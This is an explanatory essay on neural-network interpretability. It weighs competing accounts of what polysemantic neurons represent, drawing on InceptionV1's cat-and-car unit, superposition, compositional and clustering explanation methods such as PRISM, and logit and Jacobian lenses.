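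Olah and colleagues based their conclusion on pictures like these. If the neuron responded only to some subtle shape, nothing would have led the procedure to draw a cat's whiskers.

This inference was reasonable, but it assumes that the procedure draws only what the neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* had already given reasons to doubt this. Without constraints, the procedure produces unrecognizable noise that strongly activates the neuron. Researchers therefore add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures, but with the strongest constraints it can be unclear what came from the network and what from the constraint. The penalty for resemblance can also introduce unrelated details, and the article gives eyes as an example.

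Cammarata now calls the original reading an error. A Chinese-language account of the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), describes two changes of method that led to the correction. Cammarata's team kept the procedure close to the activations that real images produce, and looked at what suppresses the neuron as well as what activates it. They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. The narrow face of a fox, a jet of flame, the tapering front of a car and the spray from a fireboat all activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. On this account, the whiskers and fur appeared because ImageNet, the collection of photographs used in training, has so many cats and dogs that the procedure tends to drift toward them.

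Round shapes such as balls suppress the neuron, which supports the V-shape interpretation, because there is no particular reason to expect balls to suppress a neuron that merely responds to cats and cars. The suppression doesn't signal roundness to later layers, though, because every neuron in InceptionV1 passes its sum through a ReLU. Later layers receive zero for a ball, as they do for anything else that fails to activate the neuron.

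Olah and colleagues also listed cat legs among the things that activate the neuron, and these fit the V-shape explanation less easily. Two legs can form an upside-down V, so the neuron would have to respond to the shape in more than one orientation. It could also respond to whiskers, though more weakly than to V shapes. The cats and cars would then share a property, but that property would not fully explain the activations.

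### The car detector and the dog neurons

*Zoom In* contains a second famous example, about the connections between neurons rather than the inputs that activate a single neuron. A neuron in an earlier layer, mixed4c, detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues found that the network spread this car signal over several neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs.

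This example introduced the idea of superposition. Unlike the cat-and-car neuron, it seemed to show a network mixing cars with dogs for some reason other than trouble separating them. The network already had a neuron for cars alone and then mixed that neuron's signal with others. Olah and colleagues inferred that the purpose of the mixing was to save neurons.

Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now thinks they misread this one too. If the network had stored the car signal across the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to combine those neurons in the right proportions to recover it, as the later neuron in the pentagon example combined A and B to recover cats. But according to Cammarata, "nothing reads that combination". Cammarata also says this was the only such circuit the two ever showed, and knows of no one who has published another.

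As 高 reports, Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace signals through the circuit and to cut connections. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera squarely and looks the same on both sides. Many photographed dogs fit this description, as do cars seen from the front. Car and dog neurons in later layers can both use that information. ImageNet has far more pictures of dogs than of cars, so the visualizations showed dogs.

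These two claims need different evidence. Pictures of masks, clocks and owls could test whether the neurons detect things that face the camera. It is harder to show that nothing reads the combination, because a search can miss a neuron that does. For example, a search for a few strong connections would miss a later neuron that recovers the car signal through many small weights. Neither claim bears directly on unit 55, which could be a V detector even if Cammarata is wrong about the dog neurons.

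### Growth by small steps

The inputs in some mixed lists have no single shape or pose in common. Cammarata attributes most of these remaining cases to "recursive generalization", the essay's term for how a neuron grows offshoots during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. The main example is a neuron in a language model that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The idea first appeared in a little-noticed part of a 2021 paper that Cammarata worked on, before Cammarata had watched neurons grow over training.

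The way training updates weights is a reason to expect this kind of growth. A simple neuron might have activation max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). When an input puts the sum well below zero, a tiny change in the weights leaves the activation at zero, so training adjusts the weights only in response to inputs that already activate the neuron.

Suppose x₁ is 1 when a text contains "iy", and x₂ is 1 when it concerns home repairs. The weights start at 1 and 0, and the bias stays at −0.5. If a stronger response to "diy" would improve the model's predictions, training raises both weights by the same amount, because both inputs are 1 for that word. The table shows what happens if it raises them by 0.6.

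| Text | x₁ | x₂ | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another word with "iy" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| "diy" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| "do it yourself" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The phrase "do it yourself" played no part in this change, but it now activates the neuron slightly. Training can then strengthen that response directly, even though the phrase lacks the property the neuron first responded to. The same process can repeat with something that resembles the phrase.

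高 describes a similar case with pictures. A neuron responds to rapeseed flowers, and its responses extend along one path to other yellow things and along another to round things. They also extend to dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually to green broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would call the inputs that activate the neuron arbitrary.

Under superposition, a network stores properties together because they rarely interfere, so it could put "do it yourself" with violins as easily as with "diy". If the list instead grew by small steps, as this account holds, each item should resemble another item on the list, and the intermediate items should have come first. Researchers can check the order by running the same inputs through copies of the network saved at different points in training. If a neuron responded to "do it yourself" before it responded to "diy", this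 explanation of its list is wrong.

But such a chain may not amount to a shared property. "diy" shares its letters with other "iy" words and its meaning with "do it yourself", but "do it yourself" shares neither with an unrelated word that happens to contain "iy". Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point about the word "game". Board games resemble card games, and card games resemble ball games, but there may be no single feature that all games share. Someone who still counts games as one kind of thing could count the neuron's inputs as one kind too. The growth story does not settle the further dispute about what makes a set count as one kind.

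The neuron's history may well unite the inputs, but then what they have in common is a fact about training, not a property of the inputs themselves. The history would explain why the neuron responds to several different things, but a description of the neuron would still have to list them.

Chains may also be too easy to find. A cat resembles a cat sitting on a car, which resembles a car, so two steps connect the items on the most famous mixed list in the field. With loose enough standards for each step, a chain can connect any two things. It explains the neuron's behavior only if the intermediate cases actually activate the neuron and did so at the right time. Cammarata reports that the pattern holds in every case examined so far, but a claim about neurons in general needs cases chosen before their results were known.

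### Retraining InceptionV1

If a shortage of neurons caused mixed lists, smaller networks should have more mixed lists. Cammarata tested this by training versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range in size.

Researchers found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network. Cammarata then trained an improved version of the same size on the same data, using architectural changes that other researchers had designed to help deep networks learn. In the last layer of this version, 99 to 100% of the neurons were easily interpretable. Versions of other sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

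Cammarata concludes that the original network's problem was its architecture, which made its later layers "overflow", and that weak tools made the result look worse than it was. The comparison between two networks of equal size supports the conclusion about architecture, because if the number of neurons had forced the original network to mix unrelated properties, the improved one should have had to mix them too.

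A more extreme experiment, which 高 describes, cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still interpretable but covered more. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This may not be the hardest test for superposition, because in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, networks made rare properties share space and kept common ones apart, and curves appear in almost every photograph. But curves are rarer at any particular position in the image, which is what matters for these neurons, so the experiment still provides some evidence. Shrinking a late layer, where neurons respond to particular animals and objects, would be a more direct test.

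The results also depend on what counts as interpretable. A neuron that responds to many kinds of car is easy to accept because people already have the word "car". A smaller network might merge cars with boats in one neuron, which could be called a vehicle neuron. If it merged cars with large animals, the label might be "things one can ride". Broader neurons are easier to cover with some phrase, so researchers need to know how closely the phrase matches the activations. It would help if raters didn't know which network a neuron came from and also saw randomly mixed sets of images.

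Finally, a clean new network doesn't show what a neuron in the old one represents. Unit 55 belongs to the original InceptionV1, and when Cammarata retrains that architecture, its deep layers are still messy. Cammarata followed the least legible neurons in the retrained network and found that they were extending their responses too far, to things reasonably close to what they already responded to. This is evidence that a neuron's range of inputs grows by small steps, but the difficulties above still apply, because adjacent things need not share one property.

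### Properties that people cannot see or name

Anyone can recognize the V shape once someone points it out. Inputs might also share a property that people could not see however long they looked.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers use properties that people miss. Changing the pixels in a picture of a dog, too slightly for people to notice, can often make a classifier mistake the dog for a cat. The researchers asked whether such changes are meaningless or whether they add something that real pictures of cats also contain.

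"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image x. For two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, so that f tends to indicate the correct class. It is robust if this average stays positive even after someone makes the most damaging small change to each image. A non-robust feature can be useful on ordinary images but fail this second condition.

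Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image very slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the altered images looked like mislabelled photographs, with obvious dogs labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

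When the new classes were chosen at random, the new classifier got 63.3% of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. In a second version, all images of one class had the label of the next class in the list. Learning from the visible content of these images would consistently have led to wrong answers, but the classifier still got 43.7% of the ordinary photographs right. It must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also helped it classify real photographs.

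Later work limited this conclusion. *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes small alterations that fooled a classifier but contained nothing from which a new one could learn about real images, so some alterations exploit only the quirks of one network. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that robust properties could explain part of the result with random labels, but not the result with shifted labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that non-robust features lost most of their usefulness for networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. The invisible properties may therefore be useful for one kind of training but of little use for others.

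Buckner (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, asks whether these properties are something scientists could usefully investigate or are artefacts of how the networks process images. An artefact can still carry information. Lens flare, for example, comes from the camera but shows roughly where the sun was. But if cats and cars activated a unit because both produced the same artefact, it would be misleading to say simply that they had something in common, because they would share it only for networks of a certain kind. The description of what the unit represents could then mean little more than "whatever makes this unit respond", which is true of every unit.

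The experiment shows that failing to see a common property doesn't prove there is none. But it studied whole classifiers, and the claim that a particular unit's mixed inputs share an invisible property needs evidence about that unit.

A property might have no name even if people could learn to recognize it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models divide up the world differently and that people should coin new words for what models represent. They added new words to a model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied.

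Length and variety are concepts that people already have, so these demonstrations taught human concepts to a model. To interpret a mixed list, people would instead have to learn a model's concept well enough to apply it themselves. A new word for the concept would help only if it did more than rename the list. Calling cats and cars "carcats," for example, would not explain why they activate the same neuron. If people learned the word from some of the activating inputs and could then correctly pick out others of kinds they had not seen, that would be good evidence that the inputs shared a property.

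### Whether the proposed property predicts anything

Other researchers strongly criticized the essay. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays some of their criticism from an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda also thinks that the claim relies on too loose a sense of the word "readable".

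Hilton's objection concerns how much of a whole model people understand. It could be correct even if every neuron represented a single property, because a model's behavior depends on how huge numbers of neurons work together. inneratom-ai provides some evidence of this difficulty. For each of 23 open models, the study measured how many of the most active neurons the model needs on each token to keep the rise in its prediction loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total, with the largest Gemma 3 model needing about twenty times as many as the smallest. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the labs knows whether the methods apply to models with secret architectures, though at least some of the work probably transfers. Cammarata accepts that the findings are not a full solution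 and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's objection applies more directly to the cat-and-car neuron. After seeing a list of cats, foxes, flames and cars, a clever person can nearly always find a description that fits, and "V shape" could be one of those. Researchers can test it by using it to predict the neuron's response to new pictures, particularly those for which a plain list would predict a different response.

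| New picture | Prediction from "cat face or car front" | Prediction from "V shape" |
|---|---|---|
| Geese flying in a V | off | on |
| Martini glass | off | on |
| Round-faced cat with flattened ears | on | off |
| Flat-fronted van | on | off |

The flames and the fireboat are the right sort of evidence because they are neither cats nor cars. They would be much stronger evidence if someone had chosen them before seeing the activations than if they came from the list that first suggested the V shape.

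A description can also fail by predicting activation too often. Many photographs contain a V, in a collar, a roof or the branches of a tree. If half of all photographs contained one and the neuron activated for 5% of all photographs, "V shape" would wrongly predict activation for at least nine out of ten photographs with a V. A better description would have to specify the V's size, angle or position, and each addition would need its own test.

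*Feature Visualization* describes a small example of how to find a shared property that observers first missed. For one neuron in an earlier layer, the first synthetic picture suggested the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and curved edges. Further pictures included some without eyes and one with edges that curved the other way, so the researchers proposed the texture of fur instead. They checked this against photographs and found it broadly correct. One photograph that activated the neuron showed a spoon whose texture and color resembled dog fur. Because a spoon is not part of a dog, it supports "fur texture" much better than another photograph of a dog would have.

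Olah and colleagues tested the neurons they identified as curve detectors even more thoroughly. They drew artificial curves of varying angle and curvature, and rotated photographs until one neuron stopped responding and the next one started. They also examined the weights that built the detectors, checked which later neurons used them, and set weights by hand to make artificial neurons that behaved much like the real ones. Researchers could test a V detector in the same way, by drawing plain Vs on blank backgrounds and editing photographs of cats to remove the whiskers but keep the outline, or the reverse.

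Tigges and colleagues have tested descriptions of language model neurons in this way on a large scale. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a second model used each description to judge whether the neuron would activate somewhere in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The descriptions also made it possible to write new passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

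These results rebut the objection that the descriptions are only stories fitted after the fact, at least for strong activations. They do not show that each neuron's inputs share one property, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. A description can predict activations well by listing several things. Someone who knew only that a neuron responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" could recognize passages that activate it, and write new ones, without knowing of anything the three have in common.

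## Third view: the unit represents a disjunction, and the description should list its parts

On the third view, a unit that activates for cats and for cars represents *cat or car*, and a description that lists both parts is complete. Likewise, a researcher can describe a neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" by listing all three, without looking further for something they have in common.

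Ordinary words can have disjunctive content. A dictionary could define "sibling" as "brother or sister", for example. A unit that activates for cats and cars could be similar, in which case its activation would indicate only that one or the other is present. But the unit might instead be ambiguous, like the word "bank", which means the side of a river on some occasions and a financial institution on others. Its activation would then indicate a cat on some occasions and a car on others, and something else in the network would have to determine which. The same inputs activate the unit in both cases, so sorting and labeling them cannot show whether its content is disjunctive or ambiguous.

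### Scoring a description by overlap

The methods that produce such lists grew out of one that allowed only one label per unit. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged several image collections into one, called Broden, whose labels mark which pixels show a cat, a leg, a kitchen or the color black. They ran the images through a classifier, marked the positions where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared the marked area with the area each label covered.

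Their measure of agreement is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

A is the set of inputs that activate the unit, and C is the set of inputs to which the label applies. The numerator counts the inputs in both sets, and the denominator counts the inputs in at least one. The score is 1 when the two sets are identical. It falls when the unit activates on inputs the label doesn't cover or stays off on inputs it does cover.

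Bau and colleagues counted pixels, but counting whole images is simpler. Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of cats and 80 of cars, with no picture showing both. A unit activates for 170 images: 90 of the cat pictures, 70 of the car pictures and 10 others.

| Description | Shared with the activating set | In either set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 90 | 180 | 0.50 |
| Car | 70 | 180 | 0.39 |
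| Cat or car | 160 | 190 | 0.84 |
| Cat or car or one of those 10 images | 170 | 190 | 0.89 |
| The same, except for the 20 cats and cars that leave the unit off | 170 | 170 | 1.00 |

The third row scores much better than the first two and seems informative about the unit. The last two rows score better still, but only because they repeat the results.

Bau and colleagues kept only the top label, so they would have called this unit a cat detector, though they acknowledged that one unit might detect several concepts. They counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 0.04, far below any score in the table. Yet, as *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out, only a small fraction of units passed in ResNet, the network that did best, and only about a quarter of the labels matched any unit. Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable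 units in the last convolutional layer of the classifier AlexNet, compared with 91% of labels that people had written.

### Formulas with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used logical formulas that combine labels to describe units that no single label fits. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes, using 1,105 labels. There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. The search scores every label against the unit and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other label, using AND, OR or AND NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

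The average score rose from 0.059 with one term to 0.099 with up to ten, then levelled off. A single label can mislead. For unit 106, the best one was "bullring", which scored 0.05. A ten-term formula scored 0.17; it also covered pitches, baseball fields, and tennis, badminton and volleyball courts, but excluded football fields. The unit evidently responds to sports fields in general.

The formulas for other units are harder to read this way. The last column below gives the researchers' own interpretation, which they made by looking at the images.

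| Unit | Best single label | Best formula with three terms | Score with 1, 3 and 10 terms | Researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | vineyard | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field | 0.057, 0.127, 0.133 | fields of plants |
| 32 | red | fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring | 0.045, 0.058, 0.069 | red things |
| 21 | bookcase | bookcase OR fire station OR book | 0.063, 0.098, 0.116 | unrelated things |
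| 18 | badlands | badlands OR needleleaf forest OR slot machine | 0.047, 0.072, 0.081 | unrelated things |

The score doesn't measure coherence. For unit 32, the search tried "red", which was the right description, but a list of places that tend to be red, including bookcases and fire stations, scored higher. The list fits the unit's activations better, presumably because many red things don't activate the unit, but it explains them less well than "red" does.

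Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units along with their ten-term formulas and judged that 88 had learned something meaningful, while 40 responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88, 50 had formulas whose terms were obviously related, and ten picked out a narrower version of a label, such as water or a river that is not blue. The other 28 had formulas that looked arbitrary until someone examined the pictures. One was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the pictures all contained vertical rails, which the collection had no label for.

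For those 28 units, the second view gives the better answer. Their inputs shared a property for which a word was missing, and a researcher who stopped at the list would have reported a disjunction instead. Some of the 40 units could also have inputs that share a property. The longer formula for unit 21, for example, adds garage doors and video stores. The unit may respond to grids of rectangles, which is what bookcases, shelves of videos and the panelled doors of a fire station all look like. If so, whether a unit's inputs are classed as meaningful or unrelated depends heavily on what the inspector happens to notice.

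Longer formulas also made the units' descriptions more distinct. With one term, only 42% of the descriptions belonged to a single unit, and 15 units shared the label "pool table". With three terms, 97% belonged to a single unit, and with ten, all of them did. Mu and Andreas took this as a sign that the units are specialized. But some of the increase must come from length alone, because two units that both respond to pool tables get different descriptions even if their formulas differ only in the tenth term.

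Mu and Andreas's best evidence for disjunctions comes from an experiment. One neuron that contributed to the answer "clean room" had a formula that also mentioned igloos. They tested this odd entry on a picture of a corridor that they had not used to write the formula. When they pasted an igloo into the picture, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room", as the entry predicted. The effect was fairly reliable in this network but did not carry over to others.

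### Sorting the inputs into clusters

A formula can only use labels that someone has already applied to the data. Another approach sorts the activating inputs into groups first and then describes each group. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) does this for neurons in the image classifier Inception V3. The method takes the 100 images that activate a neuron most and groups those that produce similar activations across the whole layer. One neuron's images fell into a group of apples and a group of sports scenes. A third group, of three net-like pictures, was too small, so the method discarded it.

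The number of disjuncts depends partly on how different the researcher decides two images must be to count as separate groups. Another neuron, for example, responded to underwater scenes. Its images formed two groups at one setting, scuba divers and everything else underwater, but only one group at a looser setting.

O'Mahony and colleagues averaged the layer's activations within each group to get two directions, one for apples and one for sports. They proposed these directions as better units than the first neuron, and didn't conclude that the neuron represents *apple or sports scene*. Clustering is therefore also compatible with the first view. If the groups are far apart in the layer's activations, apples and sports can be told apart from the layer as a whole, even though they can't be from this neuron alone. *DUNE* (2026) instead groups the inputs by which units in the previous layer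 drove the activation.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) presents PRISM, the most developed method of this kind for language models. The method has three steps.

1. Sampling. PRISM runs a large collection of web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens and averages the unit's activation over each. It divides the top 1% of averages into 1,000 narrow bands and takes one excerpt from each. A plain list of the top 20 might show only the strongest kind of input, and this spreads the sample more widely.
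2. Clustering. A second model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the excerpts into five clusters by similarity.
3. Description. A language model reads the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each cluster, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes a short phrase for what they share.

PRISM gives every unit five descriptions, whether or not the unit responds to five kinds of thing. Its "polysemanticity score" is the average similarity in meaning between pairs of these descriptions, so, despite its name, a lower score means the unit is more polysemantic. One autoencoder latent scored high because all five descriptions concerned time. Seven people who wrote and rated their own descriptions for eight units broadly agreed with the scores.

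A second score tests each description against the unit. A language model writes ten new passages that fit the description, and Kopf and colleagues compare the unit's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random passages. This score, called AUC, is the chance that a passage written to fit the description activates the unit more than a random passage does. A useless description scores about 0.5. The table gives average scores over about 60 units for each model, alongside scores for earlier methods that write one description per unit.

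| Units | Earlier method, one description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Autoencoder latents for GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Autoencoder latents for Gemma 2 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasize the last column, where PRISM does best on neurons. But that column reports the best of five attempts, which has an advantage over a single attempt. When they gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other units, the best of five still averaged 0.65, about the same as the earlier method's descriptions of the correct neurons. PRISM's own descriptions scored 0.85, so they do contain information about their neurons, but part of the lead over the earlier method comes from having five attempts.

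"A or B or C" is a good description only if A, B and C each activate the unit, so the average score across entries matters more than the best score for the view that a unit represents a disjunction. The average entry was moderately informative for GPT-2 XL and close to useless for the other three sets of units. Longer lists lowered the average. With a single cluster, PRISM's description of a GPT-2 XL neuron averaged 0.75. With ten clusters, the best entry's score rose to 0.88, but the average fell to 0.61 as the clustering split coherent groups.

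The low averages may partly result from the test, which averages activation over a long passage and could therefore obscure a neuron's strong response to one word. Even so, the low averages make the polysemanticity scores hard to interpret. The five descriptions of a Llama neuron were often nearly as different from each other as descriptions of different neurons. Those neurons may respond to five unrelated things, but five poor descriptions of a neuron that responds to only one thing would also differ this much.

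Some parts may also be more closely related than they look. An earlier list had marked neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having one meaning. PRISM found that it responded to quantities and time periods, to indefinite articles, and to personal experiences or opinions, with scores of 0.98 or 0.99 for each. At least the first two are related, since "a" and "three" both indicate how many.

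*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of entries vary. One language model writes a long description, another splits it into single conditions, and an algorithm merges conditions that mean nearly the same thing. A further model then rewrites each entry several times and keeps the version that best predicts activations on text that wasn't used to produce the description. Neurons in three language models averaged between two and six entries, and the correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

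The entries can still overlap, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how many things a unit represents. One neuron's list included the word "Rolla" (the name of a town in Missouri), towns known for a notable institution, and towns anywhere in the world. The last entry covers the other two, so the disjunction just means *town*. An older method had given the same neuron one description, the names of particular American university towns, which is narrower and may well be more accurate.

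### A long enough list fits anything

The main objection to lists is that a long enough one can fit almost any activating set. One can describe each activating input by joining with AND every label that applies to it and the negation of every label that doesn't, then join these descriptions with OR. The resulting formula matches the set exactly, and so scores 1, as long as no activating input has the same labels as an input that leaves the unit off. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, note that the best possible score would approach 1 if formulas could grow without limit. In practice, researchers usually stop at about three terms because longer formulas would not help people understand the unit.

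Short formulas have a milder version of the problem. Suppose a formula shares I positions with the activating set and the two together cover U. A new term joined by OR adds a positions where the unit is active and b where it is not, so the score becomes (I + a)/(U + b). This raises the score whenever a/b is greater than the old score, I/U, so new terms face the lowest bar in the units that are hardest to describe. If a formula scores 0.84, a new term must add more than 84 active positions for every 100 inactive ones. If it scores 0.06, which is typical of the units that Mu and Andreas studied, the term needs only more than six. Six is still about twelve times what a randomly placed label would add, because the unit is active at only 0.5% of positions, but the search has over a thousand labels to try at each step.

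Other measures suggest that some of the gain in overlap does not reflect a better description. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that extra length can artificially raise the overlap. They compared single labels with three-term formulas on several measures. The average overlap was 0.05 for single labels and 0.08 for the formulas. They also hid everything in each image except what the description named and measured how similar the unit's activation remained. The formulas scored slightly lower on this measure, at 0.57 against 0.62 for single labels, although both figures varied a lot between units.

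A formula may also contain claims that can't be checked against the data. One unit's formula was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". La Rosa and Gilpin found that "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" had the same score, because no image in the collection showed a ball pit in a dining room. Only the second formula covers such an image, but without one in the collection, the overlap score gives no reason to prefer either formula. Their algorithm is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring formula, and they used it to show that beam search had missed that formula for 9% to 39% of units, depending on the network. The improvement in score was usually tiny, so quite different formulas often fit a unit almost equally well.

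One reply is to penalize length by subtracting a fixed amount from the score for each term, so that a new term is worth adding only if it raises the score by more than that amount. In the example with 100 cats and 80 cars, adding "car" raises the score by 0.34, while adding a term for one of the ten stray images raises it by about 0.005. Any penalty between these two values gives "cat or car", so the exact penalty hardly matters in a clear-cut case.

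For real units, it is less clear how many terms the description should have. For unit 18, going from one term to three gained about 0.0125 per term. If a researcher chooses among the formulas with one, three and ten terms, a penalty of 0.02 per term leads to describing the unit as a detector of badlands, while a penalty of 0.01 leads to describing it as a detector of badlands, needleleaf forests and slot machines. Nothing about the network gives a reason to prefer either penalty. The length of the description also depends on the vocabulary. If the vocabulary had a label for sports fields, unit 106 would need one term instead of eight.

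Testing the description on held-out inputs is a better reply, because nobody has to decide how heavily to penalize extra terms. In a new batch of images, the unit will respond to a different ten strays, and a term that names the old ten will cover none of them. "Cat or car" should do about as well as before. *ABD* (2026) illustrates the general danger with a task unrelated to neurons, in which language models wrote logical formulas to pick out the exceptions to a rule. On problems where several models found formulas that worked for the cases they were given, formulas no longer than the reference answer also worked for new cases 85% of the time, compared with 28% for longer ones.

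Testing on held-out inputs removes entries that fit by chance, but not errors that the unit makes regularly. If foxes in dim light keep activating the cat-or-car unit, then "fox in dim light" passes the test and joins the list. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again. Any score below 1 is treated as an error in the description, so the unit's response to a picture can never count as a mistake. The igloo in the corridor is a real example. "Igloo" correctly predicted the effect of a new picture, so it belongs in the formula, and with that entry included, the neuron's response was correct. Yet the network then classified a corridor as a clean room, and it is at least as natural to say that the neuron misrepresented the igloo as part of a clean room.

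## Fourth view: the unit represents what the rest of the network uses it for

Formulas, clusters and hidden shapes all describe a unit by what activates it. But a unit also affects what the network does next, and inputs with nothing in common may require the same effect. A fire alarm may ring because of smoke, a broken glass panel or a drop in the sprinklers' water pressure, and people leave the building in each case. We can learn more about what the alarm represents by watching the people than by comparing the causes.

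The neuron that adds "John", neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, can be understood in the same way. Shone and Dunlap open their study with it. A password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel have no evident connection as topics, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John". Much of the earlier research relied on automated descriptions of when a neuron activates, and the one for this neuron did not mention John.

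One reason to expect such neurons is that language models are trained to predict the next token. Treating two passages alike can help with this whenever the same word should follow both, whatever they are about. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic to which an interpretability tool had assigned several unrelated functions. Often the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

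This neuron could also be an example of the second view, since its inputs arguably share the property that "John" or "boat" should come next. But nobody would find this property by asking what the passages are about, and the two views still differ when the neuron activates in the wrong place. If it activates where "Mark" should come next, the passage lacks the shared property, but the neuron still pushes the model toward "John".

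### Reading an output vector

Researchers can use the logit lens to translate a neuron's output vector, a list of thousands of numbers, into words. At the end of its computation, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix W_U to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from inside the network. For an output vector w, the scores W_U w show roughly which tokens the neuron promotes and which it suppresses.

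Suppose vectors had only two numbers and w = (−2, 1). To get a token's score, one multiplies w by the token's row of W_U, entry by entry, and adds the results.

| Token | Row of W_U | Score for w | Effect when the activation is −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (−0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| Mark | (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | 0 |
| John | (1, −0.5) | −2.5 | +7.5 |

If all of the neuron's sizeable activations are negative, as the real John neuron's are, the bottom of this list describes its effect. Someone who read only the top would wrongly conclude that the neuron promotes "the".

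The logit lens assumes that a vector means the same thing in an early layer as in the last one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper of 2026, introduced a refinement that drops this assumption, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) starts from the effect of a small nudge. If one slightly changes the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t in a text, the change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at that position and later ones. A table of numbers called a Jacobian records how much each final number changes for a small change in each earlier one. The lens averages these tables:

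J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onward, and a thousand prompts. Multiplying a vector by J_ℓ therefore estimates what the later layers would typically turn it into, and W_U then converts the result into token scores. Shone and Dunlap use this lens to read neurons' output vectors.

The lens averages over contexts because the later layers may use a vector in an unusual way in any single prompt, and the average shows what the vector generally makes the model more likely to say. But averaging can also hide a use. If a vector raises the score of "river" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, the lens gives zero, although the vector changes the score every time.

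The lens, in its basic form, also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its results in roughly the first third of a model are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. The paper found that most of a model's representational features lie outside the "J-space", the set of vectors that can be built from a few of the lens's token directions. A neuron that helps track grammar might promote an incoherent list of words and still have a definite use.

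### How often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts

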